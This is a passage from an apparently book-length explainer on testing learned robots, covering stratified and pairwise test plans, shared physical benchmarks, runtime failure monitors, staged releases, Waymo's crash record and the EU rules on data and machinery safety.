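Random sampling doesn't require evaluators to know which conditions matter. If glossy floors confuse the classifier, they will appear in the sample about as often as they do in deployment. But a condition that occurs in one encounter in 1,000 will appear only about twice on average in a sample of 2,000, and has a 14% chance of not appearing at all.

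Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing from each separately. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of encounters at work, and the classifier misses a share p_h of the n_h people sampled there, the estimated miss rate and its standard error are

p = Σ W_h p_h

SE = √[Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h]

Suppose 20% of encounters across the company's warehouses are in dim light, and the miss rates are again 1% in bright light and 12% in dim light, so the overall miss rate is 3.2%. A random sample of 2,000 encounters would include about 400 dim ones. The margin of error would be about 3.2 percentage points for the dim-light rate and 0.8 for the overall rate. Testing 1,000 bright and 1,000 dim encounters instead would reduce these margins to about 2.0 and 0.6 points.

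The overall margin is smallest when the evaluators sample each stratum in proportion to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), here about 55% bright and 45% dim. A much larger share of dim encounters widens the margin. With 1,900 dim encounters and 100 bright ones, it would be 1.6 points, because 100 encounters would have to represent 80% of the cart's work. Like any weighted estimate, this one also relies on correct figures for how much of the cart's work is bright and how much is dim.

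### Covering combinations

Conditions can together cause failures that none of them causes alone, as a changed fit and a changed colour did in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. Gao and colleagues' benchmark changes one thing at a time, so it would not reveal such failures.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten factors with four levels each, such as four kinds of lighting and four kinds of clothing, give 4^10 (1,048,576) combinations. At two minutes per trial, one robot would need about four years without a break.

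Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of levels appear together in at least one trial. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each trial covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so a plan needs at least 16 trials. Standard software can usually find a plan with about 30. Software testers use such plans because many program faults appear when just one or two settings have particular values.

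A pairwise plan can easily miss failures that need three settings. There are 7,680 combinations of three settings, and 30 trials can cover at most 3,600 of them. Suppose the classifier fails only on people who are crouching, wear dark clothes and are in dim light. The plan tests each pair of these settings, but it may never test all three together. The plan can also miss a failure caused by just two settings, because most pairs appear in only one or two trials. If a pair makes the robot fail half the time, a single trial has an even chance of missing the problem.

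The plan gives rare and common settings about the same number of trials, so the success rate across these 30 trials does not estimate the success rate in deployment.

### Searching for failures

In a failure search, evaluators use each result to look for a worse one, as the Surrealist program did with its simulated drone. This finds failures with far fewer trials than random sampling, but it doesn't measure how often they will happen, because that depends on how often the conditions that cause them occur in deployment. For example, if the arrangement that made the drone crash in 25% of runs occurs in one flight in 10,000, it will cause one crash in 40,000 flights.

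Search and sampling work well together. If a search shows that the cart misses people on ladders, the evaluators can make scenes with people on ladders a stratum, find out how common those scenes are, and sample enough of them to measure the miss rate. If developers retrain the classifier on the failures, the evaluators need new scenes to find out whether the retraining worked.

### A test plan for the cart

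Suppose the company has 240 warehouses and wants one miss rate for all of them. Its evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone collects training pictures, they draw 40 warehouses at random and reserve them for testing. Developers may use pictures only from the other 200.
2. At each of the 40, a worker steers a cart through ten shifts drawn at random from the year's calendar. The camera records throughout, and a light sensor marks each one-minute clip as bright or dim.
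3. A random number generator selects 2% of the bright clips and 8% of the dim ones.
4. Two people watch each selected clip separately, without seeing the classifier's answers. For every person the cart meets, they mark the picture taken when the cart would have to start braking.
5. The evaluators run the finished classifier on these pictures once and count the misses.
6. They weight each encounter by the inverse of its chance of selection, which is 50 for a bright encounter and 12.5 for a dim one.

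The engineers should choose the test warehouses before collecting training pictures. If they first collected pictures wherever it was convenient, the warehouses left for testing might be the remote or old ones, not a random sample. Holding out whole warehouses also ensures that the robot isn't tested in places it saw in training. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in simulation with their RoboLab benchmark, which tests policies on domains entirely held out of training.

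Suppose the selected clips contain 1,000 bright encounters with 10 misses and 1,000 dim ones with 120. The raw miss rate is 6.5%, but this is too high because the evaluators deliberately oversampled dim light. The weighted rate is

(10 × 50 + 120 × 12.5) / (1,000 × 50 + 1,000 × 12.5) = 2,000 / 62,500 = 3.2%

The evaluators don't need to know the share of dim encounters beforehand, because they can use the weights to calculate it from the sample, which gives 12,500 of 62,500, or 20%.

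Encounters in the same warehouse are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between warehouses. If the 40 warehouses contribute about the same number of encounters and their measured miss rates have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, the 95% margin is about 1 point. Treating all encounters as independent would understate it at 0.6 points.

The company can then claim that the classifier misses about 2.2% to 4.2% of people in its warehouses that supplied no training pictures. The classifier will probably do better in the 200 that did. A manager whose warehouse is dimmer than most can weight the two separate rates by that warehouse's proportions. The result doesn't apply to another company's warehouses. It may also fail to hold once the carts drive themselves, because people may behave differently around a cart that a worker is steering.

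### Recording conditions and failures

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues show why evaluators should record the exact conditions of each trial. They tested a shirt-folding policy from several fixed starting arrangements and kept pictures of each. On four of these arrangements, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials on the same four arrangements. A split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 500 cases. Without the pictures, the researchers could have blamed the shirt's starting arrangement. The comparison doesn't identify which change in the laboratory caused the failures.

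The starting arrangement can matter more than the choice of policy. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the five arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If evaluators had tested one policy mainly on easy arrangements and the other on hard ones, they could have reported a large difference that didn't exist. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between competing policies, from matched starting conditions, without telling the evaluator which policy is running. They also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations do the evaluation, because those people know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

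A report should give the number of trials in each condition, when they took place, how the test conditions relate to the training conditions, and what went wrong in the failed trials. For example, two policies for placing an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The first usually failed by not grasping the bar or by dropping it. The second picked it up every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An engineer would repair these policies differently, and a customer might strongly prefer one kind of failure.

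Evaluators should also word their conclusion to match what they tested. Wibowo and colleagues want a claim of robustness to state what changed and whether it changed between training and deployment, during continuing operation, or both. A cart's success in an aisle that is always dim does not show that it can cope when the lamps fail halfway through a shift. They also recommend reporting the immediate loss of performance separately from any later recovery, since a robot may do harm before it adapts. "Robust to lighting" leaves out these details, whereas "tested in permanently dim aisles at 40 randomly chosen warehouses" is less impressive but can be checked.

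### Who or what judges success

People watching the same trial can disagree about whether it succeeded. Three of Kress-Gazit's co-authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. Testers can prevent this by writing detailed criteria before testing, such as whether the cup must stay upright, and having someone else apply them.

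People are slow and expensive judges, so developers increasingly use automatic checkers. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, including human judgement, and find a trade-off between how cheaply and often a method can give a verdict and how much a good score reveals about the task:

- Written rules are cheap to apply, but they work only if the robot's sensors can measure what the rule requires. A rule might require the gripper to close within 25 centimetres of the table.
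- Learned checkers can judge many tasks from video, but they may make mistakes on scenes unlike their training data.
- A policy's own confidence costs almost nothing to obtain, but it is only indirect evidence that the task succeeded.

Some tasks, unlike folding a shirt, allow an automatic check that is easy and reliable. Armnet, a service that runs submitted policies on a physical robot arm, has the robot press a button on an instrumented box. The box registers the press and the button springs back, so nobody has to score the 20 trials or reset the scene.

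Checker errors don't average out as trials accumulate. If a policy truly succeeds in 60% of trials, and the checker rejects 5% of the successes and accepts 20% of the failures, it will report a success rate of about 65% however many trials it scores. Evaluators can estimate the two error rates by having people judge a random sample of the trials, then use those rates to work out the true success rate, just as the cart's log gave the new share of people after the Christmas hiring. They should do this separately for each policy, because error rates depend on how a policy fails. A video checker is more likely to accept a failure when the robot leaves the cup at the very edge of the shelf than when it never picks the cup up, so the same checker can overstate one policy's success rate more than another's.

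### Shared tests on physical robots

One laboratory can seldom test in many places, so several groups have started to pool their robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) connected seven universities that use the same kind of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, and a central server assigns two policies without revealing their names. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better. A statistical model combines these preferences into a ranking. The tasks keep changing, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

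After 612 comparisons of seven policies, the researchers checked RoboArena's ranking against a reference ranking based on running every policy on every task, 4,284 trials in total. RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This supports testing on varied tasks, but the comparison favoured RoboArena because it used the same scenes and tasks as the reference ranking, while the conventional test used different ones.

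RoboArena depends on volunteers. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often did not finish their assigned evaluations, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few results. Atreya and colleagues have not tested how well the system would withstand deliberately false ratings. They also note that letting evaluators choose scenes freely makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

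*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project, which employs up to 30 full-time operators to run tests in places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. It reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026, covering five robot policies and three general-purpose AI models that control robots as agents. None of the eight succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any of six categories of task, such as opening and closing things or handling cloth.

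Those low rates depend heavily on the tasks that the operators chose. Systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Operators record the rating along with the results, so watching both systems fail may have raised some ratings. A larger share of easy tasks would have raised the average without any improvement in the robots. The operators did not choose sites or tasks at random from real uses of such robots, so even 5,699 comparisons don't give a success rate for homes or factories in general.

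The project's rankings are better supported than its success rates, though not for every robot. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves, with no rooms in common, and ranked the systems separately in each. For two kinds of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. For a third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, they agreed on 59%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

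A second part of the project shows how much test conditions can change a ranking. The researchers trained each of the five robot policies on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the evaluation site on the same robot, and then ran 25 trials per task. On one kind of arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five on the varied tasks but first after this training, with a success rate of 84%. The result after training is relevant to a buyer who will collect demonstrations in the robot's own workplace, while the result on the varied tasks is relevant to a buyer who expects the robot to work immediately. The two tests also used different tasks, starting versions of the policies and measures, so familiarity with the site may not explain the whole reversal.

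*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the partners plan to publish every trial, including failures. Other researchers could then calculate results for the tasks and places they care about, if the collection contains enough similar trials.

### How the mix of tasks decides a ranking

Unlike RoboArena, *RoboDojo* (2026) uses a fixed set of 42 simulated and 18 physical tasks. It standardises the layout, lighting and robot setup of the physical tasks so that other researchers can repeat the test. Its average score depends on which tasks its designers included.

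GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on the simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot policies. Understanding Robots examined the individual results and found that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised policies had the reverse pattern. Adding a couple more tasks that need precise movements might have put another model first.

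The mix of tasks in a benchmark can determine which system scores higher. Suppose an agent scores 90 on knowledge tasks and 20 on precision tasks, while a specialised policy scores 40 and 60. If knowledge tasks make up a share s of the benchmark and the rest test precision, the agent averages 20 + 70s and the policy 60 − 20s. The agent leads when s is above about 44%, so in a benchmark of 42 tasks it needs at least 19 knowledge tasks to lead.

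RoboDojo has since separated agents such as Astra from other models on its simulation leaderboard, which makes the comparison fairer, but the order within each list still depends on the mix of tasks. Two benchmarks can rank policies similarly because they contain similar tasks, so the agreement NVIDIA reports between RoboLab and RoboArena doesn't show that the ranking would hold for a different mix. A laboratory that wants a robot to put tubes in racks should weight the precision tasks heavily, and in this example it would choose the specialised policy even if the agent had the higher average.

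## What can be learned once robots are at work?

Once the laboratory puts its robot to work, nobody has to guess the mix of tasks, because every job the robot does is a draw from the deployment distribution. No test before release could sample that distribution. The warehouse cart collects about 200 such draws a day, one for each person it meets, without testers having to pose as workers or dim the lamps.

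These encounters provide evidence only after the company has decided to deploy, and every miss involves a real person in front of a moving cart. The encounters are also unlabeled. When the classifier misses somebody, the log shows "no person", as it does for an empty aisle, so the company learns of the miss only if the cart hits the person or someone reports a near miss. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, warn that uploading recordings only after an incident is not enough, because a reliable robot rarely has incidents even if its learned parts often make mistakes. The company also has to keep some randomly chosen ordinary recordings and pay people to label them.

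### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs or signs of failure while the robot works. After an alarm, the robot can slow down, stop or call a person. Many monitors score how far each input lies from the training data, much as RoboART does with its edited pictures. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it. When trained only on normal signals, an autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the size of the error as its score.

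Sinha and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar input matters when it harms the performance of the whole robot. A delivery drone that fails to recognise a distant bird of an unfamiliar species will probably not hit it, but failing to detect a nearby tree could destroy the drone. A useful monitor therefore has to account for what the robot will do with a wrong answer. The response to an alarm can also be dangerous, since a drone that lands whenever its camera becomes unreliable might come down on a busy road.

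A learned policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions, so a monitor that detects unfamiliarity may raise an alarm even when the policy is not failing. In one simulated task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), two robots close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of trials. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with those from familiar trials raised an alarm in essentially all of these successes.

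### Checking for erratic actions and stalled progress

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, looks at the robot's behaviour instead. A policy that uses action chunking often carries out only part of a chunk before it plans again, so successive plans overlap. If the policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then, a moment later, on the right, it may hit the obstacle. Sentinel samples many plans at each planning step, because a policy may have several good options, and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new sets of plans over the steps they share. It adds these distances up during the trial:

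η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

The monitor raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold, which Agia set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful trials. With enough calibration trials and unchanged conditions, this limits false alarms to about 5% of successful trials, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. It does not guarantee what share of failures the monitor will catch.

On the unfamiliar boxes, the best version of this check caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successes. It does much worse when a policy fails consistently, for example by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated trials with mostly this kind of failure, it caught only 44%. Sentinel therefore has a second check, which sends video of the trial to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. Given a description of the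 task and the time limit, the model judges whether the robot is still making progress. The two checks together caught 93% of these failures, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but far too slow for one about to knock something over.

Agia also tested Sentinel on a physical robot that pushes a chair into place. Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With so few trials, this result is compatible with missing up to 26% of failures. The alarm threshold also came from only ten successful trials. Even if it were set at the highest of ten scores, the guaranteed limit on false alarms would be one in eleven successful trials, or 9%.

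The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of trials, and a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. In 1,000 trials, the monitor will raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones. An operator who finds nothing wrong after most alarms may start to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then catches fewer failures or catches them later.

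Erratic behaviour also gives only a partial warning of danger. MazraehKhatiri, whose drone simulations appeared earlier, had three people label 731 simulated flights as safe or unsafe and as steady or erratic. In the two sets of flights, 64% and 89% of the unsafe flights were erratic, and between 26% and 50% of the erratic flights stayed safe. The same people judged both qualities from the same plots of the flight path, which may have made the two look more closely related than they are. The thesis also describes a monitor that applies an autoencoder to the drone's commanded headings and gives, at best, 50 seconds' warning.

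### When the right answer changes

None of these checks would detect the waste-sorting robot's errors after the city starts recycling drinks cartons. The cartons look the same as before, so the robot's inputs are still familiar. Its movements stay smooth, and it drops each carton into the rubbish on time. A video model given the old task description would score this as good progress. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for judging a model's uncertainty on new inputs generally apply only to covariate shift, whereas this is concept shift, because the correct bin has changed and the cartons have not.

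People who know the current rules can easily find the problem by checking a random sample of the robot's work. If cartons make up 10% of the items, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one carton. For an item that appears once in 1,000, the operator needs a sample of about 3,000 to have the same chance, unless someone tells them which rules have changed.

### Running a new classifier silently

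Before replacing the cart's classifier, developers can run the new version alongside the old one while only the old one controls the brakes. The cart records the new version's answer to every picture. This lets the developers test the new version on the deployment distribution without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

It also reduces the labelling. Where both versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases cancel out of the comparison:

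err_new − err_old = P(only new is wrong) − P(only old is wrong)

Suppose the old and new versions of the classifier disagree on 400 of 100,000 encounters with people. Labellers check those recordings and find that the new version missed 100 people whom the old one detected, and detected 300 whom the old one missed. The new version therefore missed 200 fewer people, give or take about 40, which lowers the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points. Before anyone checks the recordings, the developers already know that the two miss rates differ by at most 0.4 points in these encounters, so much of the evidence about the old version still applies to the new one.

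If both versions miss a person behind a pallet, they agree, and nobody looks at the recording. The developers therefore still need a random sample of labelled clips to estimate either version's miss rate. Silent running is also a much weaker test of a policy, because the robot never reaches the states that the new policy's mistakes would lead to.

### Releasing in stages

When the new version has to control robots, a staged release puts it on a few first and adds more only if the results are good. Suppose an update to the cart has a hidden fault that injures one person in every 10,000 encounters. If the company installs the update on 1,000 carts at once, they will meet 200,000 people a day and injure about 20 on the first day. Ten carts would injure about one person every five days, which gives the company time to withdraw the update.

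Ten carts need 15 days to complete 30,000 encounters. If they injure nobody, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below one in 10,000 encounters. It can then move to 100 carts, which need another 15 days without an injury to support a limit of one in 100,000. A staged release doesn't reduce the number of encounters that a claim requires, but it slows any harm while the company collects the evidence.

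The claim covers only the kinds of places where the first carts work. Companies have good reason to start in bright, orderly warehouses with experienced staff, where a mistake is least likely to hurt anyone. A clean record there is weak evidence of how the carts will perform in dim warehouses. Before expanding everywhere, the company could add a few carts in harder warehouses at each stage, with an attendant who can stop them.

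### Testing for drift

Conditions can keep changing after a successful release. A drift test compares recent data with earlier data to judge whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose 20% of the cart's encounters were in dim light when evaluators measured its miss rate at 3.2%, and 23% of last week's 10,000 encounters were in dim light. If the encounters were independent, random variation would almost never produce a difference that large, so the lighting has very probably changed. But the change hardly matters, because at the old miss rates for bright and dim light, the overall rate rises only to 3.5%. If new overalls appeared in 1% of encounters and made the classifier miss everyone who wore them, the overall rate would rise from 3.2% to 4.2%, and a test of the lighting would not detect the overalls.

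A drift test also has to allow for ordinary variation over time. Sinha and colleagues point out that a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, so its inputs differ from the training mix even if the climate hasn't changed. Comparing one night shift with a whole year would likewise raise a false alarm. Repeated testing adds to the problem. A company that runs an independent test every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can lower the weekly level or use a sequential test, like those for comparing policies.

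### Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars provide the largest public record of robots at work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes crash and mileage data for its driverless taxis. Waymo's figures below run to June 2026 and count crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the car, was reportedly injured.

| Area | Miles without a human driver (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
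|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82% below the benchmark. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% below, with about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo doesn't yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. Its total mileage is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need for that comparison, even if it caused no deaths.

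Waymo's methods have passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied them to the company's first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller but still large reduction in crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06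 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), or about 67% lower when the human rates were weighted by where Waymo drove.

The choice of benchmark matters more in particular cities. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. The true rate for human drivers on Waymo's routes is uncertain, but Waymo's injury rate in the independent study was 76% below even the lower benchmark.

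Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries, since nobody inside can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Excluding crashes with empty driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain all of Waymo's record, however. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% below the benchmark.

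Both comparisons exclude freeways, and neither adjusts for the time of day. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't measure how well a sober and attentive person could drive.

### After a software update or in a new city

The 271 million miles combine driving from all of Waymo's software and hardware releases, because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. Waymo approves each new release through a separate process before the cars use it, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

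A pooled crash rate rises slowly after a bad update. Suppose new software doubled the rate of injury crashes to 1.34 per million miles. After 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69, still 82% below the benchmark. Waymo would have to examine the new release separately, and would need about 19 million miles on it to have a 90% chance of noticing the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The whole fleet drives that far in weeks, but developers might want to release another update sooner. Crash counts alone therefore can't show whether the latest release is as safe as the earlier ones. That judgement also depends on tests, simulations and how much the new software's behaviour differs from the old.

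Waymo's record gives some reason to expect good results in new cities. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 across the five areas in the table, but Waymo's rates all lie between 0.52 and 0.86, and differences that small could be due to chance. However, Waymo chose these cities and prepared for them. Even if they were a random sample, beating the benchmark in all five would show with 95% confidence only that the cars beat it in more than about 55% of cities.

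Early figures from a new city can also mislead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with an injury-crash rate 84% below the company's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues caution that their overall result may not apply to future locations or other companies.

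Insurers have a standard way to combine old experience with new, called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to driverless cars. In a simple version, the estimate for a new city gives its own crash rate a weight of

Z = M / (M + μ/σ²)

and gives the average rate from earlier cities the rest. Here M is the number of miles driven in the new city, μ is the average crash rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the true rates between cities. Suppose μ is 0.67 crashes per million miles and σ is 0.2. After one million miles, the new city's own record gets a weight of only 6%, and it takes about 17 million miles to reach half. The answer depends heavily on σ, which five cities can measure only roughly. If the next city has snow, the earlier cities provide no direct evidence of how much the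 rate might change.

### How a good average can hide a gap

An overall crash rate combines situations in which the cars perform very differently. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. The other car is probably at fault in most of those rear-end collisions. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

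A robot can do worse in uncommon situations without affecting its average performance. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin had reported about 20 such cases since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Yet Waymo's injury-crash rate in Austin was far below the human benchmark.

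Both findings can be correct, because a rare situation adds little to an overall rate. Suppose a driverless car meets a certain situation once in 100,000 miles and injures someone in 1% of those encounters, while a human driver would do so in 0.01%. The car is a hundred times as dangerous as a human driver in that situation, but the encounters add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. A car that otherwise had Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 80% below the human benchmark. An illegal pass that hits nobody doesn't appear in a crash count, so a good crash record provides almost no evidence about how the cars behave around school buses.

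Some failures involve circumstances that few test plans would include. Teoh and colleagues describe how a car from Cruise, another driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023. They also report that the US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A single crash can reveal a situation that engineers need to test separately, though it can't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

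After a fix for school buses, the relevant evidence is how the cars behave around school buses. Suppose engineers test the new software on 299 encounters with stopped school buses, drawn at random from those the cars will meet. If it handles all of them correctly, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of such encounters. Another 100 million miles of ordinary driving would not support that claim unless someone picked out the encounters with stopped school buses and checked what the cars did.

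## What do standards and law require, and who answers for failures?

In the school-bus example, the engineers chose the 1% limit and the 95% confidence level themselves. Makers of learned robots usually have to do the same, because neither European law nor the main safety standards set a general limit on how often a learned rule may be wrong. The law and standards mostly regulate how makers collect data, test the robot and document the results.

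### Data requirements in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 covers their data, and the European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. Article 10 also requires that:

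- the data have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system will be used;
- the data reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the system's work, as far as its purpose requires;
- developers state what they assume the data represent, check for biases likely to affect health and safety, and identify gaps in the data and ways to deal with them.

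The Act's introductory recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apply the same standard to labels. Annotators who always overlook people behind stacked pallets could therefore cause a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

Article 10 gives no number of pictures, margin of error or miss rate that would make data "sufficiently" representative. It also lets developers meet these conditions with a combination of data sets. On a literal reading, the cart's makers could put all the night-time pictures in the training set and all the daytime pictures in the test set, because the two together would be representative. The test would still measure only the daytime miss rate, so an assessor should check whether the test set is representative by itself.

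### Which robots the rules cover

Article 10 no longer applies directly to the warehouse cart. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into a group of products exempt from most of the Act. In exchange, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines.

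| Robot | Does Article 10 apply? | From when? |
|---|---|---|
| Security robot that identifies people by their faces | Yes, because the Act lists this use as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with a learned safety component | Yes, through the rules for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse cart with a learned safety component | Indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
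| Driverless car or delivery drone | Not directly, but future vehicle and aviation rules must take it into account | No single date |

Lawmakers postponed the original 2026 and 2027 dates because standards and national authorities were not ready. A surgical robot of a type first sold before August 2028 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim for machinery is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

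Some household robots may fall outside both sets of rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes domestic appliances covered by EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. Under the Omnibus, needing outside assessment only because of radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Some of its rules matter for the cart even before the Commission adds the AI requirements. Depending on its risk assessment, a driverless machine must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices intended to detect any person, domestic animal or obstacle that could create a danger, or both. Errors in the logic of its control system must not lead to hazardous situations.

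Taken literally, these rules allow no dangerous misses, but where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the regulation requires makers to come as close to it as possible. An assessor therefore has to judge whether a miss rate is low enough given what other makers can achieve. Where sensor data control a safety function, the makers' technical file must describe the system's limitations and, where appropriate, the data, testing and validation behind it. The regulation does not yet require makers to show that the data are representative.

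Makers must also bring in an outside assessor for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The cart's classifier stops learning before the cart goes on sale, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that trained models with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving, but Intertek is a certification company and its reading is not official. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in November 2026, reports that the editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions.

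The Omnibus also lets EU countries permit tests of such machines in real conditions before they go on sale, under a plan agreed with a national authority. The cart's makers could use these tests to record encounters in customers' warehouses. The Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation must also reflect the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

### What four safety documents ask developers to show

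Standards go into more detail than the law. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm that cars cause without any fault, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise a person. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. The third edition of UL 4600, from 2023, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles without a human driver. *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, gives guidance on robots and other autonomous systems. None was written specifically for warehouse carts, but the cart's makers could choose to follow them.

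| Document | What developers must show about data and conditions | Number, process or argument? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, leave an acceptably low risk | A process in which developers set and justify their own numerical targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data sets suit the intended conditions and have properties such as independence | A process that supports a safety argument, with no general pass mark |
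| UL 4600 | The product is acceptably safe in its operational design domain | An argument for independent review, with no general pass mark |
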